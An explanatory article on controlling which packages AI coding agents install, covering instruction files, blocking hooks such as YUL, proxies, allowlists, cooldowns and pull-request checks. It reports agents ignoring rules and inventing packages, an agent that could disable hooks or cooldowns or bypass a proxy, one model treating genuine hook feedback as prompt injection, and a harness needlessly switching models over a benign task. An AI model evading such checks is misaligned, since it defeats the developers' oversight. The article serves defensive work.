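Some of the hypotheses are easy to confirm. Lulla and colleagues will consider the ninth supported if, in even one session under the reporting instruction, the agent names a package that doesn't exist or that the code doesn't use. The average precision and the number of affected sessions would be more useful to a developer than whether the hypothesis is supported.

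Both lists in the seventh hypothesis come from the five most downloaded packages for each function. An agent that follows the list of forbidden packages could therefore switch to an obscure package outside those five, which may be worse for the project. The researchers plan to publish the session data, so others could check what the agents chose instead.

The choice of projects could also affect the results. The task descriptions avoid naming libraries, but all five projects recreate existing software. An agent asked to build a Redis-like data store may be more likely to write its own code instead of adding a package than one working on an ordinary business application. The experiment also doesn't measure whether agents check a package's advisories or maintenance before choosing it.

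Lulla and colleagues plan to run each combination of agent, task and configuration once. To check whether one run is enough, they will first run one project without special instructions 100 times, five times for each combination of stage, agent and language. If fewer than 80% of these combinations give the same answer in all five runs, they will run everything in the main experiment three times.

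### How instructions fail

Instructions go out of date. If a team wrote "use python-dateutil 2.9.0" in `AGENTS.md` in 2025, an agent would still read that line in late November 2026, when version 4 was available. Dependabot wouldn't normally correct it, because it updates manifests, not instruction files.

Advice can also become riskier as threats change. The OpenSSF sample includes the instruction to "prefer the latest stable release", which helps agents avoid old vulnerabilities. But an agent that followed it during the March 2026 LiteLLM attack could have installed malware.

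A rule can also conflict with the task. A rule to use the latest version of Kotlin wouldn't suit the project that had to run on JDK 7. A ban on new dependencies makes sense when the task is to parse dates and the project already has a date parser, but it would force the agent to write its own cryptography if the task is to verify signatures and the project has no cryptography library.

Agents sometimes write their own security code even without such a ban. In two of Ong and Vikati's sessions, Codex wrote its own code for signed login tokens instead of importing a package. The Python version didn't check the signing algorithm named in a token, so it lacked a defense against a known type of forgery. A rule that limits dependencies should therefore make an exception for cryptography.

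Agents may not follow even a clear instruction. Vangala and Malik told agents to list every direct and transitive dependency, but the agents left out most of the packages in their JavaScript projects. Sharma and colleagues suggest that telling an agent to add Rust packages with `cargo add` could keep it from choosing old versions, but warn that it may ignore the instruction. They also found that DeepSeek sometimes rejected correct version numbers newer than its training data.

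A prompt can't guarantee that an agent will follow it, so Sharma and colleagues call OpenSSF's instruction to prefer the latest release weak. But they compared only agents with and without their blocking tool, and did not test a written instruction by itself. Most of the old versions in their experiment were in GitHub Actions files. One sentence telling the agents to look up each action's latest release might have prevented many of them, and they could test this with the same 60 tasks.

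Sometimes the user wants the agent to skip a check. Sharma and colleagues asked Claude Code to add a Java package without looking for it in the registry. The package didn't exist on Maven Central, but Claude Code tried to add it anyway, and only the blocking tool stopped it. The researchers meant the request to simulate an attack, but a developer could make it for a good reason, for example because the package is in the company's private registry. The agent could add the package and mention in its reply that it hadn't verified the name.

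## Rules enforced by tools: allowlists, blocking checks and waiting periods

A tool can block a package even when the agent ignores every written rule about dependencies. Teams can place such a check at six points between the agent's first edit and the finished product.

| Point | What a check can see | What it can block | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest write | Names and versions the agent is about to declare | Invented names, old or forbidden versions | Most transitive dependencies; packages that never enter a manifest |
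| Install command | The command, and in some tools the versions the resolver picked | Malicious or forbidden packages, install scripts | Versions typed into files that have no install command |
| Registry or proxy | Every package requested from it, including transitive ones | Any package or version outside the rules | Git dependencies, direct downloads and copied code |
| Sandbox network rules | The servers that the agent's commands contact | Downloads from unknown servers, and stolen keys on their way out | A malicious package from a permitted registry |
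| Pull-request check | Changes to manifests, lockfiles and code | The merge | Anything that has already run on the developer's machine |
| Later rescan | Versions in use, and advisories published since the merge | Nothing, but it can raise an alert or propose an update | Custom code and copied code |

Early controls prevent more harm because they can stop a package before its code runs, but later ones are harder to avoid. An agent with shell access can turn off some early controls with one command-line option, so a team needs at least one control that the agent can't change, such as a proxy or a required check on pull requests.

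### A policy check in five steps

The same procedure can run at most of these points. For a proposed package and version, it asks:

1. **Does it exist?** If the registry has no such name or version, refuse it and ask for a real one.
2. **Is it approved?** If the team keeps an allowlist and the package isn't on it, refuse it and name an approved alternative.
3. **Is it old enough?** If the release is younger than the minimum age, use the newest one that is old enough, unless the young release fixes a known vulnerability.
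4. **Does it have a known vulnerability?** If an advisory covers this version, move to a fixed version and start again.
5. **Does the license fit?** If the project's rules don't allow it, or nobody can identify it, ask a person.

Every transitive dependency that the install would add then goes through the same steps.

Suppose an agent proposed python-dateutil 2.9.0.post0 on 30 April 2026 for a closed-source product. The product's owners had approved the package, required versions to be at least seven days old and allowed only permissive licenses. The version was on PyPI and more than two years old, ecosyste.ms listed no advisories for it, and both of its licenses are permissive. If its dependency, six, also passed the checks, the agent could go ahead.

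At that time, Fedora was planning to deprecate python-dateutil as unmaintained, but none of the five steps checks whether a package is maintained. The age rule even favors abandoned packages, because they have no new releases to hold back. A team could add a sixth step that sends any package with no release in the past year to a person for review.

### Blocking a manifest write with YUL

Claude Code and OpenCode both let users run their own code before a tool call. Claude Code does this with hooks, which are external programs that can block the call by exiting with status 2. If a hook blocks the call, the model receives the hook's message instead of a result and can try again. OpenCode uses plugins for the same purpose. YUL, the blocking tool that Sharma and colleagues built, works with both agents.

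YUL reads a manifest before the harness saves it and looks up the latest release of each dependency. Suppose an agent writes a `requirements.txt` that pins numpy to 1.26.4, limits pandas to versions below 3, and lists numpyfast, which doesn't exist. YUL blocks the write and reports that the latest numpy is 2.5.4, that the pandas range should be `>=3.0.6,<4.0.0`, and that numpyfast must be replaced with a real package. It checks every retry the same way. It also checks versions in package manager commands, but lets `npm install react` through because a command without a version fetches the latest release.

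The researchers repeated their 60 tasks with YUL switched on. The table shows how many runs ended on the latest release after the agent first tried to declare an old one.

| Ecosystem | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 29 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| Maven | 5 of 6 | 22 of 22 |
| Cargo | 3 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Go | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| npm and PyPI | No stale runs | No stale runs |
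| **All** | **39 of 42 (93%)** | **52 of 54 (96%)** |

GitHub Actions and DeepSeek's Maven runs account for 78 of the 91 corrections. A check like YUL is most useful here because the agents had often typed these versions from memory. The table counts only the package that each task was about, so it leaves out some corrections. In one DeepSeek run, YUL led the agent to replace four outdated actions, which the table counts as one correction.

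But some of the corrections may have done harm. Without YUL, both agents had deliberately kept golang.org/x/tools at a version that suited the machine's copy of Go. With YUL, every stale Go run ended on the latest release, and each counts as a success whether or not that release suited the machine's copy of Go. The researchers didn't score whether the finished projects still met their requirements. A check that requires the latest release needs to let the agent justify using an older one.

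### Why five runs failed

Two of Opus's three failures came from Cargo, the package manager for Rust. Its manifest, `Cargo.toml`, can list dependencies for a specific platform in a separate table, which YUL didn't parse. Sharma and colleagues can fix this because `Cargo.toml` offers a fixed set of ways to declare a dependency. They can't fully fix it for Python's older `setup.py` because that file is a program. One DeepSeek run built its dependency list by appending "mock" to a variable, and a checker can't reliably read such a list without running the code. Newer Python projects can avoid this by using `pyproject.toml`.

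In Opus's third failure, the agent kept an older version for compatibility.

Both of DeepSeek's failures came from distrusting YUL's recommendations, which were for releases newer than its training data. In 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs and 2 Maven runs, it flagged the recommendation as a possible prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in text that the model reads). It wrote that one Java database release's version number "doesn't sound real". In most of these runs it eventually accepted the correction, sometimes after comparing the recommended commits with GitHub's own tags. In another run it kept stating that version 7 of an action didn't exist.

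DeepSeek's suspicion was reasonable. OpenCode returned YUL's text as an error from the file-writing tool, without saying where it came from, and a real attack might look like an unexplained order to install an unfamiliar version. Opus received the same recommendations and never objected. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to Claude Code, which labels the message as coming from a hook and has a system prompt telling the model to treat hook feedback as coming from the user. The two models also differ, so the label may not be the reason. Testing DeepSeek in OpenCode with a labeled message would show whether it is.

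If an agent treats hook messages as the user's words, a hook that copied a package's description into its message would give the description's author the user's authority. This is another reason to keep messages short, as YUL does by including little beyond names and versions.

### Checking the install command

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tests whether coding agents notice when a project's setup instructions lead them to an unsafe package. Bagmar and Saraf built a hook that blocks a `pip install` command if it names a misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known-vulnerable package. Sharma and colleagues report that the hook caught 10 of 11 attack scenarios.

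Without such a check, the outcome depended on the combination of model and harness. When Bagmar and Saraf changed only the harness, detection of one attack fell from 10 of 10 runs to 9 of 30, while detection of other attacks rose. A team therefore can't assume that a model that detects an attack in one product will detect it in another. Bagmar and Saraf recommend blocking the package before the command runs, because a warning afterwards comes too late to stop an install script.

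The hook and YUL catch different mistakes. An agent runs no install command when it writes a GitHub Actions workflow, so a hook triggered by `pip install` never runs. The hook also accepts old versions that have no known vulnerabilities. YUL checks the manifest, but not whether the latest release is vulnerable or malicious.

Other products work with any agent because they wrap the package manager. When someone runs an install, Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain look up the packages in a malware database and block any that are listed. They can't detect malware that nobody has reported yet, such as the LiteLLM releases in their first hour.

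Package managers also limit what a package can do while it installs. npm 12 skips unapproved install scripts and continues the installation. pnpm, another JavaScript package manager, stops with an error instead, according to *Mitigating supply chain attacks*. An agent is more likely to notice a failed install than a line at the end of a successful one. The agent may then approve the script itself, because pnpm's approval command now accepts package names directly and no longer needs a person to answer questions (Kochan, *pnpm 11.0*).

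According to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026), a dependency fetched from a Git repository could run code during installation even with scripts disabled. In February 2026, GitHub introduced an npm option to refuse Git dependencies, but npm still allowed them by default at the time. pnpm 11 refuses transitive Git dependencies by default.

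### What coding agents provide themselves

Claude Code and OpenCode can run a dependency check, but the user has to supply it. No published source appears to describe a major coding agent that verifies names, versions, advisories and licenses by default. Bagmar and Saraf write that neither package managers nor coding agents treat installation as critical to security. By mid-2026, pnpm's new defaults had made that a little unfair to package managers, but it seems accurate for agents.

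In three of the Opus runs by Sharma and colleagues, all on one task about a Windows package for Rust, Claude Code judged the request to be sensitive for cybersecurity and switched to an older model. This safeguard concerns what the user might do with the model, and doesn't check whether the package is safe for the user.

A harness can also ask the user to approve each command. The user sees `uv add python-dateutil` and has to decide from the package name alone, unless the agent or a hook has looked up more about the package. A hook that ran the five-step check could add the release date, the license and the number of new transitive packages to the approval request.

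Whoever sets up a hook should also protect its configuration. If the settings file is in the project and the agent can edit it, the agent can remove the hook while fixing an unrelated error.

### Private registries and network rules

Many companies run a private registry or a proxy server that passes on packages from the public registries. Package managers request every package from it, so it can apply the same rules to agents and people, and at every level of the dependency tree. It can refuse a package by name, version, age or license, and these rules still apply when an agent ignores its instructions or removes a hook.

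The proxy controls only the requests that reach it. If the agent's sandbox also allows connections to PyPI or GitHub, the agent can bypass the proxy by naming one of them in its install command. A company can prevent this by letting the sandbox connect only to the proxy. If that restriction covered running programs as well as installs, it would also have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending stolen keys to the attackers' server. But many agents need wider access to read documentation or call an API, and malware might be able to send stolen data through any server the sandbox is allowed to contact.

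Companies that mix private and public packages must ensure that each package comes from the right registry. Otherwise, an attacker's public package can replace an internal one with the same name. npm's documentation advises companies to own their private scope (the part of a name before the slash, such as `@myorg`) on the public registry, so that nobody else can publish under it. pnpm can record in the lockfile which registry a package came from, so that a package from another registry can't quietly replace it.

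The public registry can add a check before any user sees a release. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a queue where a new version waits until a human maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. An attacker with only stolen publishing credentials, like those used against LiteLLM on PyPI, couldn't release a version from that queue. However, a project has this protection only if its maintainers adopt staged publishing, and its users can't turn it on themselves.

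### What an allowlist entry covers

An allowlist blocks all unapproved packages. Each entry can approve all versions of a package or only specific ones, and the list can cover only direct dependencies or the whole dependency tree. Two attacks in March 2026 show why these choices matter.

The attackers who compromised LiteLLM put their code in new versions of LiteLLM itself. An allowlist would have blocked those versions if it approved only version 1.82.6, but not if it approved the name `litellm`. In the attack on axios a week later, the malicious versions added a new dependency, which installed a program giving the attackers remote access (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*). A list of package names would have stopped this attack if it covered the whole dependency tree, because nobody would have had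 a reason to approve the new dependency. If the list covered only direct dependencies, it would have let the new one in along with axios.

pnpm had to make the same choice for its list of packages that may run install scripts. It began with names and added exact versions in version 10.19, as Kochan explains. With a name alone, a trusted package that becomes compromised keeps its permission.

Covering the whole dependency tree takes a lot of work. At the ratios Vangala and Malik measured, a project with 50 declared dependencies would need about 105 approvals in Python and 570 in JavaScript. At ten minutes each, the JavaScript approvals would take 95 hours, and a list of exact versions would need more time for every update. Reviewers this busy may approve packages without looking at them properly. A company can reduce the load by letting the five-step check approve ordinary packages and sending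 only the unclear cases to reviewers.

uv's constraints file looks like a cheaper solution, but it does only part of the job. According to Astral, the company that makes uv, the file can limit the versions of a transitive package without adding that package to the project. It doesn't refuse packages that it leaves out, so a new and unknown dependency would still get in.

### Delays, old approvals and refused imports

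An agent can finish a feature in minutes, while an approval may take days. The team can have the agent either stop and wait or finish the rest of the work and list the package as an open question. Either is better than letting it treat the refusal as an error to work around.

An approval also reflects what people knew on the day they gave it. A reviewer who approved `cryptography` 41.0.3 in October 2023 couldn't have known about the advisory that followed in November. If nobody revisits the list, an agent that follows it will keep installing the vulnerable version, and a list that approves specific versions will also block the fixed version until someone adds it. Each entry should have an expiry date, or the company should check the list against new advisories daily and withdraw approvals automatically.

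When a tool refuses an import, the agent still has to finish the task. It can use an approved package, write the function itself, or copy the refused package's source code into the project. Copying defeats the purpose of the allowlist, because the refused code still runs, and scanners that read package records can't match it to an advisory or a license.

Writing the function is fine for a simple date helper but dangerous for cryptography, so a strict allowlist needs to include a cryptography library.

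No published study appears to have measured how often agents copy or rewrite code after a package is refused. Lulla and colleagues' planned experiment gives agents lists of approved and forbidden packages as instructions. Someone could extend it by enforcing the same lists with a proxy, then searching the finished projects for code that closely matches the refused packages.

The wording of the refusal probably matters too. YUL's messages name the version to use, and the agent ended up using it in nearly all runs. A proxy that returns only "403 Forbidden" leaves the agent to guess. It could instead return the name of an approved package for the same job and of whoever handles requests.

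### Waiting periods in package managers

A minimum release age, also called a cooldown, blocks releases until they have been public for a set time. According to its release notes, pnpm added one because registries remove most malicious releases within an hour. The two LiteLLM releases stayed available somewhat longer, but a one-day wait would still have blocked both.

The defaults differ between tools. JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* compares the three JavaScript package managers, and the other rows come from Astral and from Tanaka and colleagues.

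| Tool | Setting | Default |
|---|---|---|
| npm | `min-release-age`, in days | Off |
| pnpm 11 | `minimumReleaseAge`, in minutes | 1 day |
| Yarn 4 (recent versions) | `npmMinimalAgeGate`, in minutes | 1 day |
| uv | `exclude-newer`, as a date or a duration | Off |
| Dependabot (version updates) | `cooldown`, in days | 3 days |

A waiting period set to 7 means seven days in npm but seven minutes in pnpm, so an agent that copies the number from npm's configuration to pnpm's would remove nearly all the protection without causing an error. Python's pip also has a waiting period, and pipx's *Dependency cooldown* describes one option that sets it for both pip and uv.

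Waiting periods also have gaps. uv applies its waiting period only to packages from a registry, so it doesn't block new Git dependencies. It measures age from each file's upload time, and if a private registry doesn't publish upload times, uv treats the files as unavailable unless someone adds an exception. pnpm has a separate strict setting for when the only releases that fit are too new, but it is off by default.

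An agent may misunderstand a refusal. uv doesn't indicate in its error messages that the waiting period excluded a release, because Astral wants the same request to give the same result later. An agent that has just read about version 4.0.0 on a project's website might see only that no such version exists. It might then conclude that it imagined the release, or try to install it from GitHub, where the rule doesn't apply. An agent that finds the setting can turn it off by adding `--exclude-newer false` to its command.

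A lockfile created on a computer with no waiting period can bypass the waiting period on another. Since version 11.1.3 (*npm pnpm 11.1.3*), pnpm has prevented this by checking the lockfile's entries against the current rules before it downloads anything. However, installs can then fail when an update bot follows looser rules. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes Dependabot adding a new release to the lockfile and the project's automated tests then failing because pnpm blocks the install. Akaike (2026), in *I set up dependabot to match npm's min-release-age*, reports a similar mismatch between Dependabot and npm and fixes it by setting the same delay in both.

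### How projects use Dependabot's cooldown

Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular GitHub repositories that use Dependabot, from July 2025, when the cooldown setting became generally available, to the end of April 2026. Only 135 of them (9.2%) turned it on, and none abandoned it completely.

Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could identify one. In 43 of those, the maintainers were responding to a warning from a security linter, a program that checks configuration files for risky settings. People who had ignored the option for months adopted it after seeing the warning. This suggests that warnings in an agent's workflow might spread the practice faster than more documentation would, although the researchers didn't test that.

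Most adopters chose the simplest setup. Of the 244 configurations with a general delay, 157 set it to seven days. Fewer than 10% of all configurations used separate delays for major, minor or patch releases. Only five exempted any packages, including some from the project's own organization and security-critical libraries that needed quick fixes. Tanaka and colleagues stress that the popularity of seven days doesn't make it the best delay. They didn't measure whether cooldowns prevented any attacks.

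GitHub later gave Dependabot a three-day cooldown by default. Security updates still arrive immediately.

### The newest release or a tested one

YUL and a waiting period can conflict. Suppose version 2.0.1 of a package came out an hour ago and the project uses npm with a seven-day minimum age. If the agent pins 2.0.0, YUL blocks the write and recommends 2.0.1, but if the agent then pins 2.0.1, npm stops with an error because that version is too new. The agent can proceed only by dropping the pin or turning off one of the checks.

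During the LiteLLM attack, YUL would have rejected a pin to the last safe release and recommended the malicious release for as long as that was the latest version in the registry.

Sharma and colleagues have good reasons to prefer new releases. A fix can't protect a project that hasn't installed it, and they point out that cooldowns make update bots wait longer to replace old versions. They also cite an argument that projects should update faster because the number of newly discovered vulnerabilities is growing. But a new release has had little scrutiny and may contain ordinary bugs or malware.

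If a package's latest release is older than the waiting period, an agent can satisfy both rules by using it. The rules conflict only over releases from the past few days. Security fixes among these are urgent, but most of the other releases can wait.

Both kinds of conflict have come up in real projects. The data-processing project Apache Airflow adopted a four-day wait three days after the LiteLLM attack (Potiuk, 2026, *Add 4-day cooldown for uv dependency resolution*). Airflow already required a package version that was less than four days old, so Potiuk had to lower that requirement to the previous release. In *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates*, Shigeoka (2025) describes a 24-hour wait that blocked an urgent security update until the team made an exception.

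### A malicious release followed by an urgent fix

The timeline in the table below uses an invented package, example-http. The project starts on version 4.1.0, and the table shows which version an agent would get if it resolved the dependencies again at each point.

| Time | Event | Always newest | Seven-day wait | Seven-day wait with an exception for fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:00 | An attacker publishes 4.1.1 | 4.1.1 (malicious) | 4.1.0 | 4.1.0 |
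| Day 1, 12:00 | The registry removes 4.1.1 | 4.1.0 | 4.1.0 | 4.1.0 |
| Day 10, 09:00 | The maintainers publish 4.1.2 and an advisory about a flaw in 4.1.0 | 4.1.2 | 4.1.0 (vulnerable) | 4.1.2 |
| Day 17, 09:00 | Version 4.1.2 is seven days old | 4.1.2 | 4.1.2 | 4.1.2 |

Always taking the newest release exposes the project to malware for three hours. Applying the wait to every release avoids the malware but leaves a published flaw in place for a week, while attackers can read the advisory. Exempting security fixes from the wait avoids both problems.

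In pnpm, the third rule looks like this on day 10:

```yaml
minimumReleaseAge: 10080      # minutes, equal to seven days
minimumReleaseAgeExclude:
  - example-http@4.1.2        # fixes the flaw in 4.1.0; delete after day 17
```

The entry names one exact version, so if an attacker publishes 4.1.3 the next day, the seven-day wait still applies to it. `pnpm audit --fix` can add these entries automatically, listing the lowest patched version for each advisory. npm's exceptions cover every version of a package, so someone should delete the entry once the fix is old enough to pass the waiting period. When the waiting period blocks a fix, `npm audit fix` keeps the vulnerable version, prints a warning and exits with an error code, which an agent can detect. uv can set a different cutoff date for one package, and a cutoff just after the fix's upload would admit the fix but no later releases.

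An exception should depend on an advisory in a database that the project trusts. A release note that mentions a security fix isn't enough, because an attacker can write one. For the same reason, an agent shouldn't add exceptions on its own judgment. A pull-request check can block any change to the exclusion list until a person has compared it with the advisory.

A waiting period also protects users only if someone else finds the malware before the period ends. FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware by accidentally installing it, and the discovery might have taken longer if everyone had been waiting. But discovery doesn't depend only on early users, because security companies such as Socket also scan new releases.

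### Pinning and floating versions

A floating version lets a project take new releases without a change to its manifest. Agents often add a floating version without deciding to, because `npm install` records a range that allows minor updates and `uv add` records only a lower bound. npm has an option to save exact versions instead.

Pinning a package keeps out malicious new releases of that package. But He, Vasilescu and Kästner, whom Sharma and colleagues cite, argue that pinning alone can't defend against supply-chain attacks. The package's own dependencies can still change, and pins go out of date. Sharma and colleagues cite an industry report in which the median dependency in production was 278 days behind its latest major version.

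Floating versions can let in breaking changes along with fixes. Tanaka and colleagues cite studies of Maven packages in which even minor and patch releases broke existing code.

For an application, a lockfile gives most of the benefits of both version ranges and exact pins. The manifest can keep a range, the lockfile fixes every version in the dependency tree, and an update bot proposes changes after the waiting period. Dependency versions then change only when someone merges an update.

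GitHub Actions needs different treatment because the tags that workflows usually reference can be moved to different code. YUL recommends using a commit SHA instead, which a bot then has to update. Renovate's *Minimum Release Age* explains that Renovate may judge an action's age by the original release date, so if an attacker moves an existing tag to new code, the update can pass the waiting period at once. The earlier pin still protects the project, but only if nobody merges the bot's update without reviewing it.

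Too long a waiting period can also prevent pinning. When Renovate requests replacing a tag with a SHA, it applies the waiting period to the newest matching release. If an action keeps publishing updates before the period ends, the request may never pass, and the workflow stays on a movable tag. Renovate suggests a shorter wait, or none, for this kind of change, since it only pins the code the project already uses.

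### Pull-request checks and later scans

A pull-request check can run the five steps again on every package the change adds to the lockfile. The lockfile lists the exact versions the resolver picked, including transitive dependencies that a manifest check would miss. The check can also flag changes to the controls, such as a new allowlist entry or a shorter waiting period.

The check can block the merge but can't undo an installation. If an agent installed a malicious package to run its tests, the package may have copied the developer's keys before the pull request existed. A package that the agent ran with npx may not appear in the pull request at all.

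Automatic merging removes the human part of this review. Tanaka and colleagues cite an earlier study in which outside automation merged 8.17% of Dependabot's pull requests. They also found that 20% of the repositories that had adopted a cooldown used GitHub's own automatic merging on at least one Dependabot pull request. Merging quickly is reasonable for a small fix that has passed the waiting period, provided the dependency check is mandatory and the agent or bot can't turn it off.

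New advisories can be published for any package in the project after the merge. A daily scan of the lockfile catches these, and update bots can then propose the fixed version. Because Renovate and Dependabot let security updates skip the waiting period, the fix can arrive the same day.

A scanner can report no vulnerabilities because it didn't read the project's dependencies. For example, pnpm's lockfile can now contain two documents, and a scanner that reads only the first reports no dependencies, no vulnerabilities and no error. A team can test for this by adding a package version with a known advisory to a copy of the project and checking that the scanner reports it.
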